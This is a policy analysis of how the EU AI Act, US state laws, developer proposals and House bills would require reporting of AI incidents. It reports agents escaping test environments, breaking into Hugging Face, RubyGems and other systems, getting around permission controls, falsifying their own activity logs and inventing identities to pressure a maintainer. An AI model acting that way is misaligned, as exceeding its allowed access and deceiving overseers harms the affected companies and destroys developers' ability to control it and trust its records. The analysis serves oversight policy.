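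OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but it did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems in May, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The institute argues that the Act, read literally, might not have required OpenAI to report either incident.

Nobody died or fell ill in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, which the incident probably didn't cause, because property in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects and the agents broke into computers without physically damaging anything.

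LawAI traces the problem to the Act's history. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose and added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They based the new reporting duty on the existing definition without adapting it, so it works much less well for an agent that breaks into websites than for a faulty medical device.

The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. That phrase could cover only attacks on the model, such as theft of its weights. LawAI thinks it also covers attacks by the model, because the Commission's examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code also refers to breaches that a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to. On whether the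 Hugging Face breach was serious, LawAI points out that about 1,200 agents were involved, that they got around the controls separating them from the internet and from each other, and that some falsified the records of their own activity.

The next difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The main attacker was an internal OpenAI model that the company never intended to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, and that a report leaving out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

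Many lawyers would also cite the Act's exemption for any "research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). MLex (2026) reports that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify this as soon as possible. It would be strange to treat such a test as contained just because its designers intended it to be.

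The RubyGems attack raises the same problem with the word "property". OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Under LawAI's broader reading, this could count as a cyberattack by a model and therefore be reportable if it was serious. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report it.

OpenAI may also not have known that its agents were responsible. In that case, the Code's five-day deadline had not started, and a broader definition would not have helped. The Code's instruction to search for incidents might have helped, because OpenAI could have compared RubyGems' public announcement of the attack with its own logs.

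The purpose of the reporting duty supports LawAI's reading. Regulators need to hear about new dangers, and an agent that escapes its test and attacks another company is an obvious example. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A developer facing a large fine for failing to report could argue that it shouldn't be punished unless the Act clearly states what it must report, and a court might well agree. Changing the definition would be safer, but that requires legislation. In the meantime, LawAI wants the office to confirm in its guidelines that attacks by models count, and to clarify whether near misses do. LawAI thinks near misses should count if they point to a materially greater systemic risk.

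California is dealing with a similar problem. An executive order directs state officials to recommend a new definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face breach.

### The Commission's inquiries in 2026

The Commission knew about the Hugging Face breach by the end of July. Foo (2026) of Reuters reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission. Anthropic had announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

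The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later. On 1 September it announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, a possible first step towards formal investigations (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the office had decided that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were not enough.

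The Commission is preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

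The same sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption if the incidents show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. If the Commission opens proceedings, much of its first major case may therefore concern whether it had the right to bring the case.

### Does the power to fine discourage frank reports?

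The inquiries show the advantage of having one body in all three roles. When the voluntary disclosures weren't enough, the office sent its own requests without having to persuade another agency to act, and both companies replied. CAISI could have asked the same questions, but it had no power to require answers.

The disadvantage is that other developers may share less. Two companies briefed the Commission in July and may face formal investigations by January, so a lawyer at a third company might conclude that it is safer to say as little as possible. That would be partly unfair, since both companies had already made their incidents public and the Commission would have asked about them anyway. But the lawyer's job is to protect the client, and the Act doesn't separate the officials who read incident reports from those who prepare fines.

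Fining developers for failing to report incidents doesn't guarantee that they will report, because a report may reveal other breaches that carry the same maximum fine. For example, a developer might discover that poor security allowed an agent to escape and break into another company. If it hides the incident, it risks a fine for failing to report, but if it reports the incident, it may reveal that it breached its duty to protect the model. The developer will probably report if it expects someone to find out, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it is confident that nobody will.

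OpenAI's conduct provides little evidence on whether the threat of fines discourages reporting. It reported the Hugging Face breach, which was already public, but not the RubyGems attack, which nobody had yet linked to OpenAI. This looks like a company avoiding a regulator, but the threat of a fine is at most a small part of the explanation. The RubyGems attack happened in May, when the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, and OpenAI isn't known to have told CAISI or AISI about it either.

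LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report incidents. The strongest version would protect them from sanctions, as in aviation. Under a milder version, the office would state that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will monitor them instead of punishing them. The Commission has already promised "increased trust" to companies that follow the Code.

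The AI Office is better placed than CAISI to make such a promise because, like the American aviation regulator, it can impose penalties and so could agree to waive them. It could begin with near misses, since no one has a clear duty to report those and the office would lose few cases by promising not to use the reports. Its promise wouldn't bind data protection authorities or civil courts, so a developer would still have to consider both before reporting.

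The office may also have a conflict of interest similar to AISI's, because developers that follow the Code send it reports on how they have assessed and reduced each model's risks. If officials read such a report without objecting, a later incident would call their own judgement into question.

### Technical depth compared with AISI

The AI Office has fewer technical specialists than AISI. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in 2026, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The experts who led the work on the Code wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people. They saw AISI as a model for hiring because it pays technical staff unusually well for government, recruits quickly and has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also feared that the best candidates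 would go to AISI and similar bodies unless the Commission changed its procedures. The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

The office can make up for some of this with outside help. It can appoint independent experts to run evaluations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's work on advanced models. But experts hired for a single evaluation may not be available when a report arrives outside working hours. The experts behind the Code also worried that nobody at the office had the job of following developments in frontier AI. An analyst who doesn't know how the newest agents behave may not be able to tell which of two similar reports is alarming.

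Testing experience probably matters more than the number of staff. AISI has tested models since 2023, often before their release and sometimes without their safeguards. The AI Office has been able to demand access only since August 2026. Its access is more secure than AISI's, because a developer can't withdraw it after a disagreement, but it may cover fewer models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market, and the main attacker in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model. A developer could let AISI examine such a model immediately, but the AI Office might first have to show that the Act applies.

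The two kinds of body could in principle work together. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries if they have agreed to protect it, and LawAI hopes American officials will benefit from this. It is unclear whether CAISI or AISI could receive this information, since neither describes itself as a regulator.

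## What have developers proposed in exchange for overriding state laws?

Developers have offered to tell the US government more about their models if Congress overrides the states' AI laws. OpenAI's first offer, in March 2025, was to share information voluntarily, and it did not cover incidents. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted Congress to require incident reporting. Both accepted that a federal requirement could replace the states' reporting rules, although Anthropic set much stricter conditions. Neither company said which agency should receive the reports.

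### OpenAI's offers in 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied on 13 March, proposing a "voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government. The government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills that Lehane counted in state legislatures. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, as the companies' single "front door" to government. Less than three months later, the department turned the institute into CAISI.

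"Access" mainly meant that federal agencies could test models, including on their own secure premises. Lehane didn't define "learnings" or mention incidents. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and capabilities on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", so a developer could have chosen whether to tell it about the water company's stolen password.

In return, companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and strong protection for any information they shared. They would also get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's one example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, a duty that OpenAI's plan did not include.

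The government would have gained little that was new. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under President Biden. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

OpenAI tried a different approach in August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with CAISI.

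The letter doesn't mention incident reporting, but its two options would have led to different reporting duties. A developer that signed the Code would have to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, though not to California. One that chose CAISI would have only a testing agreement, so it might have satisfied California without having to report incidents to anyone. The law Newsom signed seven weeks later accepts a federal substitute for its reporting rules only if the substitute is about as strict as the state's own.

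Other companies made similar requests in 2025 without offering as much. Google asked the government to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, but the summary of its requests does not include a channel for reporting incidents. Meta warned that differing state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*.

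### From voluntary sharing to a duty

In April 2026, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a list of early ideas for discussion, included a system for companies to tell authorities about failures, misuse and near misses. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June, went further. It would make reporting mandatory, with "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to comply.

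Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states work out a common set of rules, Congress adopts and extends them, and the federal law then overrides state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their powers over other subjects, such as child protection and the environmental effects of data centres. CAISI would get a permanent basis in statute, more money and the job of evaluating the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release.

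The blueprint's one-sentence paragraph on incidents would have companies report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models", including dangerous behaviour by a model and unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI gave no deadline and did not say who would receive the reports. CAISI is the obvious candidate because OpenAI explicitly proposed sending it the findings of regular independent assessments of developers.

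This duty is broader than the state laws, which mostly require death or injury. The water company's agent was a deployed model, and taking a password might count as dangerous behaviour even though nobody was hurt. But the duty also omits the near misses on OpenAI's April list, and it covers only deployed models. That excludes models still in training or testing, which caused most of the known agent incidents of 2026. The duty might therefore not have covered the posts that OpenAI's agents were leaving on a German wiki at the time.

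After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents like this one, including break-ins. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

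On 9 September, Lehane (2026) added in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should give "prompt written notice" to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation. The next day, OpenAI told Services Australia about a break-in by its own agent, which it had recorded at least four weeks earlier.

That notice would go to the victim, so the government would learn of the break-in only if the victim passed it on or was itself a public body. OpenAI would have notified RubyGems, but nobody would have been able to connect that case with the wiki's. Lehane supported a federal duty to report other serious incidents, but three months after OpenAI proposed the duty in its blueprint, he said the company was still working out which incidents it should cover.

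### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic (2026) published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. It is more specific about reporting and gives the government more power. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows the state laws, except that theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is injured. A developer would have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it or having good reason to believe it occurred. The report would go to a "designated Agency", which Anthropic doesn't name, and then to other relevant federal agencies and national laboratories.

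The same agency could seek penalties from a developer that failed to report, with larger penalties for repeated violations and for companies with higher worldwide revenue. This would make it more like the EU AI Office than like CAISI. Companies now report to CAISI, which has no such powers but would gain them if Congress gave it the job.

Anthropic also argues that government needs a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, and offers several options. Under one, the agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence or enough access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and forbid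 it to act on its own view of the risk.

An incident is not one of those grounds for action, so reporting one would not directly give the agency a reason to stop the developer's model, although the report could influence the next evaluation. This gives companies somewhat more reason to be candid than if any report could lead to a ban.

Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework, and then only on the specific functions the federal law covers. Those functions could include reporting closely related to catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would also accept a single federal channel for those reports. Under its proposal, complying with federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, calls for "surgical" preemption and leaves subjects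 such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

| | OpenAI, March 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Not mentioned | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Threshold | None | Critical incidents with deployed models, undefined | Four-part definition close to the states' |
| Recipient | Commerce Department, for voluntary sharing | Not named | A designated agency, not named |
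| Deadline | None | Not given | 15 days |
| Confidentiality | "Strong protections" for shared information | Not stated for incident reports | Exempt from public records laws |
| Can government stop a release? | No | No | Yes, under several options |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden on the same risks | Overridden only where an equally strong federal law applies |

Neither of the June 2026 proposals would clearly have covered that summer's break-ins. For example, Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests, but nobody was injured. Under its own definition, Anthropic would therefore have had to report the break-ins only if a model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

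### What each side would gain and give up

The companies would report incidents to one recipient by one deadline. From January 2027, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident will have to notify four offices in three states, though the three laws share a definition, so it can send the same report to all four within 72 hours. The larger benefit to the companies would be protection from future state requirements. California, for example, is already considering a broader definition of a critical safety incident.

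OpenAI's blueprint would also legally protect developers that share safety information with each other, including what they learn from incidents. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, reads this as a request for protection from competition law. Khan warns that protection broader than existing law gives for sharing information about cyber threats could let competitors coordinate on when to release models and how capable to make them.

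In exchange, companies would accept mandatory testing and a reporting duty that the federal government enforces. Under Anthropic's plan, the penalties could be far higher than those under state laws.

The companies want preemption in return for their support. The federal government would gain a view of incidents across the country, but Congress could achieve this without overriding state laws. It could create a federal reporting duty alongside the state ones, or pay CAISI to collect copies of reports that states are willing to share.

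States would lose the power to impose penalties, receive incident reports and publish annual summaries. Losing the penalties may matter least, because they are so low. It would matter more that state attorneys general lost any right to see reports, such as the one in Illinois, and any other legal way to receive them. The public could also lose the state channels for reporting incidents, and neither developer proposed a federal equivalent.

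The care home might still be able to sue. Anthropic would preserve claims under state law. OpenAI rejects blanket protection from liability and would preserve accountability for "severe harms", but Khan notes that most liability law depends on whether a company behaved carelessly, not only on how bad the result was. The care home's three hours without water might not count as a severe harm under OpenAI's proposal.

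### The case against fifty regimes

The developers' strongest argument against separate state rules is about emergencies. If every state had its own definition, form and deadline, the people who understand the model would spend much of the first three days after a serious incident helping lawyers decide which states required a report and what each report had to contain. The reports would then go to 50 offices, few of which would employ anyone able to understand them, and no office would receive them all.

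Companies also argue that frontier safety is a national matter. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out technical reviews that need classified information. BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, made a similar case and proposed that Congress set national rules on frontier safety and preempt only state laws on that subject.

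Another common concern is the effect on small companies. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups couldn't afford to navigate (Fortune, 2025). This is a weak objection to the existing reporting laws, because few startups come near their thresholds for computing power and revenue.

The patchwork is also mostly a prediction. Lehane cited 781 bills, and OpenAI (2025), a later post about the letter to Newsom, cited 1,000. Those bills covered AI in general, and most bills never become law. Only three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents, and their definitions match. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice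 had passed. OpenAI cites the agreement between the three states as the reason Congress could now adopt their approach.

The state laws set different deadlines and recipients for reports, and a fourth state could choose a different definition. A common federal form and a rule that one report satisfies every state would solve most of that problem, and states would still receive the reports.

### Could the federal system be ready in time?

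Khan's analysis considers what OpenAI's blueprint would need in order to work, leaving aside the company's motives. A reporting duty needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. OpenAI's proposed duty has none of these, while Anthropic's has all but the named recipient.

The reporting threshold is probably the hardest part. Khan notes that four years after the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled what companies must report. The phrase "dangerous model behavior" in OpenAI's blueprint could cause a similar dispute. A broad reading would cover every time the water company's model tried a password it hadn't been given, while a narrow one might cover almost nothing.

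Open-weight models leave a further gap. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what happens. If the water company had used such a model, only the company would have had logs, and neither proposal would require it to report.

Khan's main warning is that developers could face neither state nor federal rules for a time. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal system would need methods for measuring risk and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. The 2022 cyber incident law has gone more than four and a half years without a detailed rule. If Congress overrode the state laws in January 2027 and the new recipient took as long to define a reportable incident, no frontier developer would have a legal duty to report one to an American authority until the second half of 2031 at the earliest.

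Congress could avoid the gap for incident reporting, at least. Khan notes that it could copy SB 53's definitions and penalties, which are already in force. It can't copy ways of measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself, but an agency needs only an address, staff and a definition to receive a report that someone has stolen a model's weights.

The developers' wording could allow a gap between the end of state reporting duties and the start of federal reporting. OpenAI would override state laws once the federal framework is "in place", which could mean when the president signs the law or when the system is working. Anthropic's condition is that Congress "enacts" a strong regime, and a regime can exist in law for years before anyone is ready to run it. A safer rule would keep each state's reporting duty in force until the federal recipient certifies that it is accepting reports.

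Even a system that starts on time could be weak. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the exchange might be worth making but worried that an administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that Congress might weaken state laws that were already compromises. If Congress overrode state action on every frontier risk and then never legislated again, states would have given up their powers in return for modest transparency.

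The override of state laws could also outlast an effective federal recipient. Congress would have to pass another law to give the states their powers back, whereas a new commerce secretary or a smaller budget could weaken the recipient within a year. An expiry date on the override would reduce that risk by forcing Congress to reconsider it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes one draft bill that would restrict state laws for three years.

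## What would the bills in Congress make CAISI do?

Only one of the three House proposals compared here would make CAISI the federal recipient of incident reports, and its sponsors have since dropped the idea. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, under which developers would report to CAISI's director. Seven weeks later they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would send the reports to a new official in the Commerce Department and does not mention CAISI. Also in June, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would send them to the commerce secretary. None of the three is law as of December 2026.

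| | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Director of CAISI | Secretary of Commerce; CAISI not named | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; CAISI not named |
| Covered firms | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if revenue exceeds $50 million a year | Developers of models that the secretary designates as a significant risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |
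| Trigger | Unauthorised access to weights, failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control | Seven categories, including attempts to evade oversight, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | Critical safety incident, in four parts |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
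| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Set by the secretary | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Confidentiality | Confidential channel, access only for staff who need it | Exempt from public records laws; barred as evidence against the developer | Confidential channel, access only for staff who need it |
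| Onward sharing | State attorneys general who opt in; yearly summary to Congress and the president | Other federal agencies; ten congressional leaders, within 48 hours in the gravest cases | State attorneys general who opt in; yearly summary to Congress and the president |
| Effect on state law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | None on state reporting duties | Bars "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting, with no end date |
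| Funding | Up to $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | None | None, apart from fees for registering developers |

Under both of the Obernolte-Trahan texts, the recipient of ordinary incident reports might never hear about the most urgent incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the 24-hour reports as going to CAISI, but the draft sends them to a law enforcement agency. The draft also makes the 24-hour duty an exception to the ordinary reporting duty, so a developer that had called the FBI about an agent shutting off a hospital's power could argue that it had no duty to tell CAISI as well.

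The daily penalties would make failing to report on time much more expensive than it is under state law. OpenAI had recorded its agent's break-in at the Australian health portal by 12 August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the break-in had counted as a loss of control, and OpenAI had told the Commerce Department that same day, the report would have been 26 days late and the maximum penalty would have been $26 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

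None of the three reporting duties includes notifying the victim, so none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. They also don't require developers to keep the logs of an incident, a step expected of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice.

### Does it matter which part of Commerce gets the reports?

Moran's bill lets the secretary decide who receives the reports. The secretary could give them to CAISI, the export control bureau or a new team, and could move them a year later. CAISI would be the obvious choice, since it has the testers and the agreements with developers, but a developer writing its internal rules couldn't assume that CAISI would receive its reports.

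A developer would also want to know whether a report could lead to another letter like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. Moran's bill bars any government from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except over the reporting duty itself. But it lets agencies use reports to respond to risks to national security or public safety, and the secretary could probably cite that exception to restrict a model.

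The FRONTIER Act deals with such letters directly. It would let the secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after at most 45 days unless a final order replaced it. The developer could demand a hearing, and breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. A letter that cited a lesser risk could still fall outside this rule.

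Naming only the department has one practical advantage, because a duty to report to the secretary would still apply if the centre were renamed. The government renamed the centre in 2025 and again in 2026, and a bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would rename it once more.

The FRONTIER Act's choice is harder to defend. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one line in the bill's definitions creates the new under secretary's office. The bill authorises no appropriation for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to open the reporting channel and write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for the private organisations that check them.

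The post also notes that the secretary alone would choose this under secretary, whereas the president appoints all the department's others and the Senate confirms them. It suggests an innocent explanation, that the sponsors retitled a job they had originally designed for CAISI's director. It predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", though it doesn't expect much from CAISI either after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

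The sponsors could still add money and staff. The more basic problem is that the bill separates the reports from the people best able to interpret them. If the developer of the water company's agent reported the stolen password, the report would go to the under secretary, but the CAISI analysts who could rerun the repair job on an unreleased model would work elsewhere in the department. The bill limits access to staff with a specific need to know, and it doesn't specify that CAISI's staff have one. The secretary could fix this by moving CAISI's staff into the new office or putting CAISI's director in charge of it, but could also keep CAISI and the office separate.

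### What would count as an incident?

The FRONTIER Act's four-part definition of a critical safety incident has gaps in every part. It broadly follows the state laws, but two of the parts drop their requirement of death or injury.

The first part covers accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without permission. If a contractor copied the weights onto a personal drive, the developer would have to report it even if nobody ran the model. The developer would not have to report a failed attempt by hackers to reach the weights, even one that lasted a week.

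**Catastrophic harm.** The second part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises. As in the states, this means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. If an unsupervised agent attacked a payment network and caused $2 billion in losses, the harm would qualify. Losses of intangible property count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, so this part would not cover a terrorist attack that killed 60 people with a chemical weapon if the model had only repeated instructions available on a public website.

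**Loss of control.** The third part reads, in full, "Loss of control of such model", and the bill doesn't define the phrase. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. The main attacker was an internal model, but that probably wouldn't exclude the incident, because the bill's definition of a frontier model includes models that are merely used in commerce, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A model that writes fraudulent emails at a criminal's request wouldn't qualify, since it did what its user wanted.

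The water company's agent is somewhere in between. It got around the company's permission settings, but the developer could argue that being able to switch the agent off at any time meant it never lost control. With up to $1 million a day at stake, a cautious developer might report the case anyway.

**Deceiving the developer.** The last part repeats the states' category for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that falsified its activity records to hide that it had given itself access to its developer's training systems could fall into this category. The agent in AISI's July test that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer would not, because the person it deceived was not its developer.

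The June draft had a much broader trigger, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", and didn't require the failure to be serious. Read literally, this would cover every jailbreak, and users of popular models find those constantly. CAISI could have received thousands of reports about filters that failed once, which would have made a report about the stolen passwords hard to find. The sponsors were probably right to remove this trigger, but they didn't replace it with a narrower rule for near misses.

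Moran's bill comes closest to covering the incidents that an analyst would want to see. Its first category includes attempts by a model to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". If the secretary had designated the model, this would cover the logins at the water company and the bakery, as well as the failed attempt at the law firm. A separate category covers near misses, but only those in which luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. A developer whose own safeguards stopped the attempt would not have to report it under that category.

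The bill also requires reports of certain dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to speed up AI research without being prompted. One office would receive both these reports and the incident reports. That would suit CAISI, which already tests for many of the same capabilities.

### Which bills give CAISI a legal basis, and who would enforce them?

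The Great American AI Act draft would establish CAISI in statute within 60 days of becoming law. It would authorize up to $100 million a year, which is about ten times the centre's current budget and more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs for all its assigned tasks. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. CAISI could also pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which is well below what leading AI companies offer but far above the normal federal scale.

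Some of the money could come from fees on large developers. Fees would create less of a conflict of interest than donations, because a developer that disliked CAISI's findings couldn't refuse to pay. CAISI would set the fees by a public rule and could charge no more than its costs.

The US attorney general would sue for penalties, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. CAISI itself could not fine anyone, but it could no longer call itself a non-regulator, because it would license the private organisations that audit large developers and could order an extra audit after an incident. The auditors would have a right of access to the developer's records, staff and systems. CAISI could see their unredacted reports and supporting material, which would give it an indirect way to obtain the logs that it can only ask for today. It would also have to tell Congress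 every year which legal powers it still lacked.

The FRONTIER Act keeps this arrangement but gives CAISI's part to the under secretary. The power to order an assessment after an incident would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If a smaller frontier developer sent a two-page report, the under secretary could set rules on what future reports must contain but would have no clear way under the bill to demand the logs behind the two-page report.

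Under Moran's bill, the secretary would receive reports and enforce the duty to report. The secretary could subpoena witnesses and records, impose penalties after a hearing, and order a developer to supply information it left out of a report. Because these powers are for checking compliance with the reporting duty, the secretary could use them to uncover an incomplete report but not to force anyone to repair a model.

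In return, Moran offers the best legal protection of the three. The care home's lawyers couldn't obtain the developer's report or any documents the developer created only to prepare it, although they could still prove their case from other evidence, such as the agent's logs. The other two texts expressly exempt audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports, so a developer would have to rely on the act's general protection for confidential business information.

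The Obernolte-Trahan texts also let the attorney general of any state ask for copies of incident reports and then sue the developer for breaking the reporting rules. This preserves some state oversight and may reassure states that stand to lose their own laws. It would also make developers more careful about what they write in the reports, since up to 50 attorneys general could read them.

Another change between June and July could make unreported incidents harder to discover. The draft protected employees who report violations of federal AI law, with double back pay for anyone wrongly dismissed, but the FRONTIER Act has no such protection. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The two could pass together, but the reporting duty doesn't depend on that bill.

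H.R. 9363 would also give CAISI a statutory basis. When the House Science Committee considered it in June, Obernolte offered amendments to raise the centre's funding limit to $100 million and to let it hire enough technical experts, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more funding and thought the right figure might be even higher. But he wanted to avoid a number that would "undermine future progress on the bill", according to the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

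If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act in their current forms, CAISI would have a permanent legal basis, but a different office would receive AI incident reports.

### The objections to overriding state laws

Members of both parties have opposed preemption. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

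The sponsors' main argument for a national framework is that the risks cross state borders. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan called for a clear framework written by both parties. In a passage quoted by DLA Piper, they added that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". After introducing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road" while focusing on the largest companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

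This is a good argument for a national reporting duty, but not for making states give up theirs. Moran's bill would create a national duty and leave the state ones in place.

The two Obernolte-Trahan texts would override state law in different ways. The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. It defines development as what happens before a model's release, and it would not affect state laws on what happens afterwards. California might therefore have kept its right to receive reports of incidents with released models but lost it for models still in training. DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

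The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing incident-reporting rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means obligations that states create after the act passes, California, New York and Illinois would keep their current rules, and developers wouldn't get the single reporting channel they want. If it means any obligations beyond the federal ones, those states might have to stop enforcing much of their current rules. According to the LessWrong post, the bill would stop states from passing new laws, but a court would probably have to decide what "new" means.

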